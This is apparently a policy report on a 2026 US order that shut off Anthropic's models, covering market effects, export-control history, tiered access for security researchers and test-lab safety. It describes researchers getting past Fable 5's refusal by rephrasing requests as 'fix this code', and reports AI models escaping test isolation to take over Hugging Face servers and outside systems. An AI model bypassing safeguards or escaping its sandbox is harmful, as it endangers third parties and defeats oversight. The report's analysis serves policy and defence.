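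Most predictions that the order would help China came from people with a stake in the issue. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, criticizing the order's timing. The security executives who signed the open letter against the order wrote that it had "created market uncertainty", but they wanted to use the restricted models themselves. They may be right, but they offered a forecast without any count of customers.

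### What Zhipu gained

Zhipu's half-year results cover only the months before the shutdown and the 18 days it lasted. Revenue grew fivefold to 954 million yuan, or about $142 million, but this was about 30 per cent below analysts' forecasts, according to Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续*. Growth after June was much faster. Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* reports that annual recurring revenue (current subscriptions and usage projected over a year) had reached $1.6 billion by the end of August. That is more than five times first-half revenue at an annual rate.

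Zhipu roughly doubled its average price per token between the start of the year and late August while token volume grew more than fortyfold, as 李 reported in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*. Price cuts alone therefore can't explain its growth, and customers evidently wanted its models. But The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* puts Anthropic's yearly rate at over $65 billion at the end of July, and Zhipu's $1.6 billion was about 2.5 per cent of that. Zhipu also lacked the computing power for a sudden influx of customers, and admitted that shortages at busy times had affected its service.

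Zhipu may have gained more from the stock market than from new customers. Its market value briefly passed HK$1 trillion in June after GLM-5.2 came out, and in July it raised about HK$31.4 billion by selling new shares to pay for training and computing power. A few weeks of investor enthusiasm can therefore help a rival fund stronger models later. Nobody has shown how much of that enthusiasm came from the American order and how much from the quality of the model. By the end of August the shares were about 60 per cent below their June record.

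### Whether Anthropic's customers came back

The day after the order, Fortune suggested the order might make investors less keen on Anthropic's planned share sale. A recent funding round had valued the company at $965 billion. When Anthropic listed on 19 November, its valuation reached about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third.

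However, Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarterly revenue rose by about $6.8 billion and then by $5.4 billion. The controls were in force during the last 18 days of June, so sales lost during the shutdown would have reduced second-quarter revenue, when growth was fastest. Lasting damage to customers' trust would have shown up in the third quarter.

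The slowdown has other possible explanations. Anthropic says in its filing that lower prices and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, a bit over two-fifths of the shortfall in growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi blames customers' dislike of several recent Claude models, worries about how long Anthropic keeps the data that Fable 5 users send it, strong competition from OpenAI, and possibly seasonal effects. He does not mention the order.

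The number of customers that had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months also grew, from about 950 a year earlier to more than 11,900 by 30 September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Because the count covers a whole year, it would still include a large customer that left in June. Anthropic clearly recovered overall, but some foreign customers, who had the most to fear from another order, could have left without it showing in these totals.

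Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar restrictions could recur and cause "significant reputational harm", as quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that customers left.

### What keeps customers in place

A developer using a marketplace like OpenRouter can switch models by changing a line of code. Switching is harder for a company whose staff use a supplier's applications every day. More than half of Anthropic's customers that spend at least $100,000 a year now use both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from about 30 per cent at the end of 2025. Customers who need the most capable model also have few alternatives. In May, the Commerce Department's testers estimated that Chinese models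 were about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*.

Some governments have closed part of the market to Chinese suppliers. In early 2025 Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices, and Italy's data protection authority blocked its chatbot. These rules mostly cover DeepSeek's own app and website, which send data to China. A private company that runs DeepSeek's published weights on its own servers sends nothing to China, although it still has to trust a model that someone else trained.

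Regulated industries seem more cautious. On LaunchLemonade, a platform that builds AI agents for them, Claude and ChatGPT were still the most used models, but GLM-5.2 had reached the top five. One small platform can't represent banks or hospitals in general, but its usage suggests that distrust of Chinese models slows switching without stopping it.

### India, Europe and home-built systems

An opinion piece in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, described the order as a sign that Washington now treats AI models as strategic assets, as it already treated chips. That gives other governments a reason to want AI that Washington can't switch off. Many already wanted this before the order. India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with about $1.25 billion over five years for computing power, domestic models and other work. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion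 fund for very large AI data centres. The June order may have strengthened support for these programmes.

Small budgets limit what such programmes can replace. India's mission comes to about $250 million a year, less than Zhipu, which is well behind the frontier, spent on research and development in the first half of 2026. European suppliers have not taken over much demand either. Mistral, the leading French developer, handled 0.6 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens over the year to August, according to Journal du Net, although it also sells directly to companies and governments.

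A state that wants independence quickly can instead run an open-weight model in its own data centres. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CNBC that companies increasingly want cheaper systems they can control and adapt, which now often means Chinese models. The same is probably true of governments. American access controls could therefore push a country that wants independence from Washington towards Chinese technology, even if no Chinese company earns anything from it.

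Those countries would still depend on China for the next model. Reports mentioned in The American Conservative suggest that Beijing might restrict exports of its best models. If it does, these countries could keep the weights they had already downloaded but would fall further behind each year.

### Whether researchers move

Mint's piece also points out that the United States built its lead partly on global talent, yet the order shut foreign researchers out of their own employer's models. American laboratories employ many such researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank, used papers from a leading AI conference in 2022 to estimate that about 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Some of the foreign graduates have since become citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not affect.

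Foreign staff at Anthropic regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, and few people change jobs or countries that quickly. A longer ban might move jobs abroad as well as people. The economist Britta Glennon found that American multinationals that could not get enough H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers, hired more people at their foreign offices, particularly in Canada, India and China. A laboratory could do the same if its foreign staff became hard to employ at home, but the June order would have prevented this because it barred Anthropic from supplying the models to foreign staff anywhere.

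### Encryption controls in the 1990s

For much of the 1990s, American companies could freely export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, so the export versions were far weaker than the 128-bit products sold in the United States. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit message in three and a half hours using about 250 computers.

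Foreign customers wanted stronger encryption than American export products offered, and other suppliers sold it to them. The German company Brokat, for example, offered banks software that added strong encryption to the weak export versions of American browsers. A survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made outside the United States in June 1999, up from 656 in December 1997.

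Estimates of the loss varied widely. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the National Research Council thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum for the market affected. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, forecast in 1998 that the American economy would lose $35 billion to $96 billion over five years, or at least $7 billion a year. Its figure included slower growth in electronic commerce and other indirect effects, which are much harder to attribute to export rules. The products Hoffman counted are also hard to attribute to those rules, because demand for encryption was rising everywhere as the internet grew. The count also does not show how many products each company sold.

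Washington lifted most of the controls in January 2000, before the five years were up, so nobody could test the larger forecast. By then the controls had helped foreign specialists, but American software companies still dominated browsers and operating systems.

The encryption case fits Sherman's point that export controls on software have a poor record, and it applies best to open-weight models. A control on a hosted model such as Fable 5 holds back the capability for longer, because foreign companies could not reproduce the model from a published method the way programmers abroad could reproduce encryption. But Anthropic's customers also had more reason to look for a foreign supplier, because they could lose access to the model, whereas a bank that had bought American encryption software could keep using it whatever the US government later decided.

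### Satellite export rules after 1999

In the 1990s, American satellite makers helped Chinese engineers investigate failed launches of Chinese rockets, and Congress feared that the advice had also improved China's missiles. So from March 1999, it treated commercial communications satellites as munitions. Foreign customers, even those in allied countries, needed State Department approval at several stages of a purchase, including technical discussions with the manufacturer.

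European manufacturers used the American controls as a selling point. Alcatel, a French company, offered satellites without controlled American parts, and China launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, on a Chinese rocket in 2007. Ryan Zelnio, writing in The Space Review in 2006, put the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing at 83 per cent before the change in controls and 50 per cent after it.

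Here too, the estimates depend on who made them. In a US government survey, space companies reported losing about $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 because of the rules, or nearly $600 million a year. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, later claimed $21 billion in lost satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, or about $1.9 billion a year.

The rules were not the only possible cause. Demand collapsed after the telecommunications bust of 2001, and European manufacturers, with government support, were becoming more competitive anyway. Operators worldwide also ordered only about two dozen large satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could change a country's share by many percentage points. Even so, Congress eventually accepted the industry's argument and allowed looser rules, which took effect in 2014.

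The satellite case shows that controls on physical goods can also drive customers away, and that allied suppliers may gain as much as the rival does. The comparison with AI is weakest on timing, because an operator that bought a European satellite kept it for about 15 years, while a company that moves its traffic to DeepSeek can move it back the next month. The satellite rules also lasted about 15 years and the June order only 18 days, so the satellite figures are a better guide to what a permanent licence requirement would cost than to what a short order would.

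### When strict rules spread instead

Strict rules don't always drive business away. A company that can't afford to leave the European market, and finds it cheaper to make one product than two, follows EU rules everywhere. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. In 2023, for example, Apple put the EU's required charging port on its new iPhones worldwide. The effect occurs only if it is hard to sell different versions of the product in different markets.

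American export rules can also spread beyond the foreign buyers they target, including to Americans. In the 1990s, some software companies sold only the weak export version of their encryption, even in the United States, because maintaining two versions was expensive. The June order affected Anthropic's American customers for a similar reason.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted that parts of the AI Act would spread abroad, especially its rules for high-risk uses. The EU has postponed those rules, so the prediction remains untested. The Act's duties for general-purpose models offer some evidence. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on how to meet them, while Meta refused. A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities to comply with the Act has also tested the model it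 sells outside the EU. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act became law, so the EU is not solely responsible for their safety practices.

It is much easier to split AI services by location than to split phones by charging port, and companies have often chosen to delay them in Europe:

| Service | First launch | EU launch | Delay | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
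| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Nearly 4 months | Data protection |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | About 18 months | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | About 5 months | Digital Markets Act |

All three services reached Europe before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so they are evidence about EU digital law in general, not the Act. Companies may also blame the law when a product was not ready to launch. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide in July 2026, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

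The delays gave European AI companies months with fewer American competitors, and fear of a kill switch may have added to demand for their models. Mistral's small share of OpenRouter's tokens suggests that most developers who could choose freely still used American or Chinese models.

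## Tiered and pre-cleared access for security researchers

An access control does the most harm to the state that imposes it when it cuts off people whose work the state needs, and security researchers are the clearest case. They look for vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone break into or disable a computer system, and report them so the software's maker can fix them. Criminals and spies look for the same flaws. To show that a flaw is real, researchers often write a small program that triggers it, called a proof of concept, which an attacker can adapt for an attack. Removing a model's ability to attack software therefore also removes much of its value for defence.

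Developers have responded with tiered access, which depends on who the user is as well as what they request. For example, a vetted hospital security team gets capabilities that an anonymous customer does not. Pre-clearance would go further by having a government approve such users in advance, so that they keep their access when it imposes controls on everyone else.

### The open letter against the June order

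Two days after the US order that shut off Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to withdraw the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted just over 40 signatories at first. SC Media, a trade publication, later counted 126, including at least 26 current or former chief security officers and 21 chief executives. The total was close to 150 by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

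*Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the signatories called Anthropic's new models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They argued that the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards only let people check code for security problems, which they could already do with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models or the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.7. They wrote that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while adversaries advanced, and asked for an open, scientific way to assess such risks.

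The government feared that China would get hold of Mythos's abilities, and Amazon's chief executive had reportedly called officials about his researchers' findings. The fear was reasonable because only safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5. If they failed completely, anyone with an account would have had something close to Mythos 5. Some people doubted that this was the real motive. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration had weakened other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic.

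Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers took code with known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked several models to look for security problems in it. Fable 5 refused. When the researchers instead told the models to "fix this code", they got answers that they could turn, with some manual work, into scripts for testing the repairs.

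Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, while people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that Fable 5 was writing proofs of concept. Both descriptions can be true, since a script that tests a repair usually has to trigger the flaw in the unrepaired version. The case shows how similar the two uses are. Moussouris had also signed the letter, however, and so was not a neutral judge of which use mattered more.

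### Whether attackers had comparable models

The best evidence for the signatories comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested models on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*. A difference of one run could easily be chance, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better on individual expert tasks. But Mythos Preview was the version before Mythos 5, so the gap in June may have been larger.

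A comparable model is also not much use to an attacker if it refuses the attacker's requests. The public version of GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) even for a known vulnerability, and OpenAI gave only vetted users access to the version that would write one. Kimi 2.7 had no such barrier because its weights were public. However, press accounts of the letter mention no test showing that Kimi matched Fable 5, and the UK institute estimates that the best open models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

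The signatories' narrow claim is better supported than their broad one. Other public models could review and repair code, and Anthropic said they found, without any workaround, the same minor flaws as in the demonstration it had seen. It is much less clear whether other models could have done everything an unguarded Fable 5 could do.

Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security start-up, complained that the letter's statements "contradict each other". If other models are just as good, defenders could have used those and lost little. He added that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway. His objection is fair, but a defender has to find nearly every serious flaw while an attacker needs only one, so using a slightly worse model may hurt defenders more than attackers. Security teams also need time to switch tools, and the order gave customers no notice.

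Moussouris overstates her case when she writes that the controls did nothing to impede attackers. Anthropic has reported foreign groups using Claude for cyber operations, so some attackers do rely on American models. A state's hackers can presumably switch to another model or build their own tools, while less skilled criminals probably depend more on whatever is easy to get. A blanket control would hold back some of these attackers along with every defender who obeys the law. Nobody has counted either group, but a government can avoid holding back defenders by making exceptions for them.

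### From Glasswing to Daybreak

The 50 or so original partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing included Apple, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more partners from over 15 countries, including power, water and health organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes Anthropic's estimate that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

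OpenAI started with a broader group. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February, with automated identity checks for individuals, and in April planned to extend it to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). On 10 August it split its Daybreak programme into two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for more advanced work, including attacks on systems the user has permission to test.

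Anthropic moved in the same direction on 6 October, when it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program. The table combines the rules from Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) with accounts of OpenAI's programme.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, no tier | Anyone | Reviewing one's own code, repairing known flaws, sorting security alerts | No approval needed |
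| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming that flaws are real | Anthropic, usually within two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Anthropic, with a target of two weeks |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Attack tests on power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks | Anthropic with the US government, no target |
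| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | General models with fewer filters, for defensive work | OpenAI |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Models trained specially for cyber work, including exploits | OpenAI |

To create its tiers, Anthropic mostly varies the filters around a single model. Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, and Mythos 5.2, which only vetted users get, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI also varies the filters for Daybreak Blue, but it gives Red users separate models trained to refuse less. It released the newest of these, GPT‑6 Cyber, on 5 November. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the limits a researcher sets.

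Anthropic and OpenAI have each published tests of how much their access tiers unlock. Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten multistage attack scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* gives OpenAI's figures for how many sensitive requests its models completed, such as requests to bypass a login or gain administrator privileges.

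| Test | Public access | Defensive tier | Offensive tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: attack scenarios completed | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| OpenAI: sensitive requests completed | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95% |

The tests measure different things, so the rows are a poor guide to which company is stricter. But in both cases, the offensive tier adds nearly all the dangerous ability. A company can therefore grant defensive access fairly freely, and should put most of its vetting effort into the offensive tier. This makes work harder for defenders who need to show that several small flaws can be combined into a serious attack, since the defensive tier will usually block them partway.

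Anthropic normally requires participants in its programme to let it keep their data, for 30 days in the case of Mythos models, so that it can look for misuse. Some organisations already have an exemption, and Anthropic is preparing a system in which eligible customers store the data themselves while automated checks run on it. OpenAI may also limit access for customers who don't want it to keep records. Its conditions for both Daybreak tiers include identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations about how customers will use the models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*.

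Companies can also give defenders a model's findings without giving them access to the model. In August, Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't ask the model for an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that most of the risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model. For a small firm that only wants its software checked, this may be better than tiered access because the firm doesn't need an employee who could pass the vetting, but it is less useful to a researcher who wants to test an unusual idea.

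### What vetted users have found

By Anthropic's count, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. About a quarter of these flaws, more than 33,000, were of critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks these numbers are too low because only some of the partners supplied data.

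OpenAI has reported smaller numbers, for different kinds of work. Its Codex Security tool had contributed to fixes for over 3,000 serious flaws by April. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Google has fixed one of them. They also found more than 400 flaws in an operating system's core that could give an intruder greater control.

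These figures are good evidence that vetted users really use the models, but weaker evidence about safety. The companies that sell the models reported them, and Anthropic's totals count discovered flaws, which protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. It is also unclear how many of the flaws the same teams would have found with older tools.

Volunteers maintain much of the most widely used open-source software, and they can easily receive more reports of flaws than they have time to handle. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in model credits to help with this, partly to automate repairs. If repairs remain the bottleneck, wider access to models that find flaws will improve security less than one would expect from the number of flaws found.

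The strongest case for giving defenders early access is that their advantage is temporary. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which defenders can repair systems before attackers everywhere have similar tools. If open models trail frontier models by four to seven months in cyber work, an 18-day shutdown uses up between 9 and 15 per cent of that time, by the author's calculation. That loss is modest, and smaller for a team that had a good substitute, but a control lasting several months could use up the whole window.

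### Keeping defenders' access when a control arrives

A company's access programme cannot protect its members from a government order. Anthropic had already vetted the Glasswing partners, but in June they lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else. The government's stated worry was that strangers might get around Fable 5's safeguards. Cutting off the partners did nothing to reduce that risk, because they already had the abilities a stranger would gain by bypassing the safeguards.

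A standing exemption would avoid this. The government would recognise certain tiers in advance, check how companies vet people for them, and ensure that any emergency control lets verified users keep their access unless officials have a reason to suspend a particular user. Commerce did something similar two weeks into the June shutdown, when it let named American organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. With a list agreed beforehand, those defenders could have kept their access during those two weeks. If officials feared that foreign spies had infiltrated some partners, they could still suspend those partners.

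Researchers would also need to know how to get access. Anthropic tells applicants which documents to provide and when to expect an answer, whereas De Mooy found that the US government had published no criteria for early access. Reviews can still miss published targets, and Anthropic acknowledges that Red Team reviews now take longer than two weeks because of high demand. An official deadline should therefore include a default, such as letting existing users keep their access until the agency decides. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion, but a government that withdraws access should have to give reasons and allow an appeal.

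Foreign staff raise a harder problem. The June order treated nationality as a measure of risk, so it put a Canadian who had worked at Anthropic for years in the same class as a foreign intelligence officer. Vetting by risk would depend on a person's ties to foreign armed forces or intelligence services, how much of a model's inner workings the job exposes, and whether the employer controls the devices and monitors for misuse. Anthropic already requires background checks and company-controlled devices for its two higher tiers.

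Nationality says something about risk, because a government can pressure citizens abroad through their relatives at home. A risk-based system could count it as one factor without making it decisive. But hurried officials might make it the main test again, since a passport is much easier to check than a person's loyalties.

A government can also act in steps before it shuts a model down for everyone. One possible sequence would be:

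1. Officials give the developer their evidence in writing and set a date for an answer.
2. The developer blocks the particular technique and accepts some false alarms while it improves the filter.
3. The developer turns off the affected ability for unverified users and leaves vetted users alone.
4. The developer withdraws the model from the public, while verified defenders and the staff working on the problem keep access.
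5. Officials order a full shutdown, which ends on a fixed date unless they renew it and explain why.

In June the government took something close to the fifth step within a day, but Anthropic eventually solved the problem mainly with the second, a new filter for the reported technique. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that the stricter filter sends ordinary debugging to a weaker model. Users in a vetted tier could have a looser filter, so this would mainly affect people outside that tier.

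A fixed sequence would be dangerous if officials had to follow it in an emergency. If criminals were already using a model to spread an attack, waiting for the developer's written answer could let the attack spread further. A sensible rule would let officials skip steps but require them to justify doing so afterwards, perhaps within a week.

### The Wassenaar dispute and the cybersecurity exception

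Export law has dealt with a similar problem. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control "intrusion software" to stop companies from selling hacking tools to repressive governments. But they wrote the rule so broadly that it also covered people who report vulnerabilities or help victims of an attack, and these people often have to send details abroad within hours.

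When the Commerce Department proposed an American version in 2015, many security companies and researchers objected, and the department withdrew it. Moussouris was one of the technical experts who then helped the United States renegotiate the international text. In 2017 the members agreed to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response.

The American rule took effect in March 2022 with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies export controlled hacking tools to most countries without applying for permission. The exception excludes embargoed states and most government users in a longer list of countries. It also doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without their owners' permission. It generally doesn't cover private users in countries such as China, but even there a company may share what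 is needed to report a flaw or respond to an attack.

This is a useful model for AI because it puts who the user is and what the work is for ahead of nationality. It also shows that a government can control a dangerous tool without stopping the exchanges that defenders depend on. The main warning is that more than eight years passed between the Wassenaar decision and a working American exception, while leading laboratories now release a new frontier model about every seven weeks. Officials would need to write an exception for AI before the next emergency.

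The comparison is less exact for enforcement. A company that exports a hacking tool may never learn how the buyer uses it, but the developer of a hosted model can monitor each request and end access the same day. An exception for vetted users should therefore be safer for AI models than it was for hacking tools.

### A flaw in a widely used library

Suppose a freelance researcher in the Netherlands suspects a flaw in an open-source library that millions of phones use to open images. She asks the public version of Claude to help confirm it, but the filter blocks her request. She has a paid account, so she applies for Defense Access as an individual. She shows her passport, may have to take a live photograph of herself, describes her work, and links to a public record of flaws she has reported before. Anthropic aims to give her an answer in two days.

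She can now use Mythos 5.2 to confirm that the flaw is real. Anthropic's rules allow her to report it to the library's maintainers as part of her own research, but she would need separate approval to do the same work for a client. Anthropic keeps her conversations for 30 days, including the details of the unrepaired flaw, so she has to trust the company's security.

The maintainers may ask whether an attacker could take over a phone this way. To show that, she would have to write a full exploit, which requires Red Team access, a tier closed to individuals. She could ask a vetted testing company to write it or send the maintainers what she has. The maintainers can apply for Defense Access themselves, though a public model may be enough to write the fix.

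Suppose that Washington issues another order like June's while the maintainers are still working. Anthropic has to cut off the researcher because she is a foreign person, even though it approved her earlier. It also has to cut off any maintainer who is not American. The flaw stays open in the meantime, and anyone with a comparable model can find it.

With pre-clearance, the researcher's approval would include a standing exemption, because she lives in an allied country, does not work for a government, and is reporting a flaw under an account that Anthropic monitors. She would keep working while new applicants waited. If records showed that she had tested systems without permission, officials or Anthropic could suspend her access without suspending anyone else's. The added risk seems small, since Opus 5.5 completed only 4 of 50 attack scenarios in Anthropic's own test of the defensive tier,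 although Mythos 5.2 is stronger.

She also had time to apply, which a company under attack may not have. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that filters had left Hugging Face's staff unable to use frontier models while they responded to the July break-in. An attack can be over before even a two-day review is finished, which is a good reason to vet likely victims before they need help.

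### Who gets left out

The first Glasswing partners included some of the richest companies in the world. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new centre of power that helps decide which defenders get the best tools. A security company that gets a model months before its competitors can win customers from them. The AI companies also sell their own security products, so they have an interest in who gets access.

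OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told CNN that OpenAI should not be the only judge of who gets access, and that such tools should not be reserved for "the Fortune 50" (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). But OpenAI still approves Daybreak's members. Handing the decision to officials would remove the companies' conflict of interest, but it would also let an administration grant or refuse access as a political favour. The June dispute shows why a company on bad terms with the White House might not welcome that. Clear public criteria would limit both the conflict of interest and the political favouritism.

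The exclusion has become less severe. In the summer, Moussouris expected most organisations would never qualify for Mythos. Since October, individual researchers, open-source maintainers and small companies have been able to apply for the model under Defense Access. A small testing firm can reach the Red Team tier without a well-known accreditation if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work.

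Independent researchers are still barred from that tier. Many important discoveries come from people working alone, and the rule favours an average researcher at a large company over an excellent one who works alone. Anthropic may exclude them because an employer can supervise its staff and can lose its own access if they misbehave. A government or professional body could vouch for independent researchers and investigate complaints about them, though it wouldn't see their daily work as an employer does.

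Anthropic reviews Specialized Access, the top tier, with the US government, so a European company that tests power grids depends on Washington's approval even when no export control is in force. Allied governments could reduce this dependence by vetting their own companies to an agreed standard, if the United States accepted the results. Washington would have to trust their checks and would probably want the right to refuse particular companies.

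### Misuse from inside, stolen accounts and open models

Vetting can establish who someone is more easily than what they will do later. A professional tester could use a tool against a company that never agreed to a test, and a model usually can't verify a claimed permission. Anthropic asks Red Team applicants to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and it keeps records that could reveal a false confirmation. Those records help most after an attack, although monitoring might catch a long one before it finishes. Organisations exempt from data retention are harder to monitor, so an exemption makes most sense for those with strong internal supervision.

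A thief who steals an approved account gets past the vetting altogether. The risk grows with the number of accounts. If each of N accounts has the same independent chance p of theft in a year, the chance that thieves take at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each user's account has a 0.1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, an organisation with 25 users has about a 2.5 per cent chance of losing at least one, and a programme with 3,000 users has a 95 per cent chance. The 0.1 per cent rate is assumed for illustration, since neither company has published a rate of theft, but a large programme should still expect some thefts and limit what a thief can gain from each one.

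Anthropic reduces the risk from stolen accounts partly by making access keys expire. Defense Access users must replace theirs at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they may no longer use long-lived keys at all. They will also need a login method that a fake website can't copy. The higher tiers add limits on outgoing network connections, and Specialized Access requires managed devices. A thief would then usually have to control an approved device, which is harder than guessing a password, although state intelligence services can do it. Keeping the top tiers smaller than the lower ones also limits the number of accounts most worth stealing.

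Identity checks should also make bulk fraud harder. Anthropic says Chinese developers distilled its models through thousands of fake accounts, which would have been much harder to create if each had required a passport and a live photograph. But someone determined to get a single account could still pay a real person to apply.

Open-weight models could make tiered access pointless. Once anyone can download a model as good as Mythos 5.2 and remove its safeguards, a filter on Anthropic's model offers little protection. Moussouris expected in June that many foreign and open models would match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. If she is right, tiers can at most delay attackers from getting a dangerous ability.

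Tiered access may give defenders a head start. If vetted users get each new model four to seven months before an equivalent is free to download, they can repair the flaws it finds before most attackers have a comparable model to search for them. The benefit depends on the speed of approvals and repairs. A researcher who waits three months for permission has lost much of the head start, and may instead run an open Chinese model without vetting or usage records.

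## The same safety standards for every test lab

Test labs need more dangerous versions of a model than vetted security researchers do. To find out whether a model could carry out a serious attack, a lab has to let it try, and testers learn little about the abilities of a model that refuses most requests. Developers therefore often give the US government's testers models with safeguards reduced or removed, as Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The lab also gives the model tools, targets and time, so a realistic test is much like a real attack and can harm people outside the lab if its isolation fails.

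In 2026 it failed several times. A review before launch or a ban on foreign users would have done little to prevent these failures, because they happened inside the labs.

### What went wrong in 2026

OpenAI ran the test that led to the July attack on Hugging Face. Its models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI admitted that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. If so, the company was monitoring its own test lab less closely than it monitors its customers.

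OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of the break-in, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. Afterwards, it planned to restrict network access throughout its research, confine running models more tightly, monitor their written reasoning and centralise its response to incidents.

The attack led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that models had broken into outside organisations in six of those runs, and into the same organisation in four of the six. A contractor, Irregular, had supplied the test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the environment connected to the internet.

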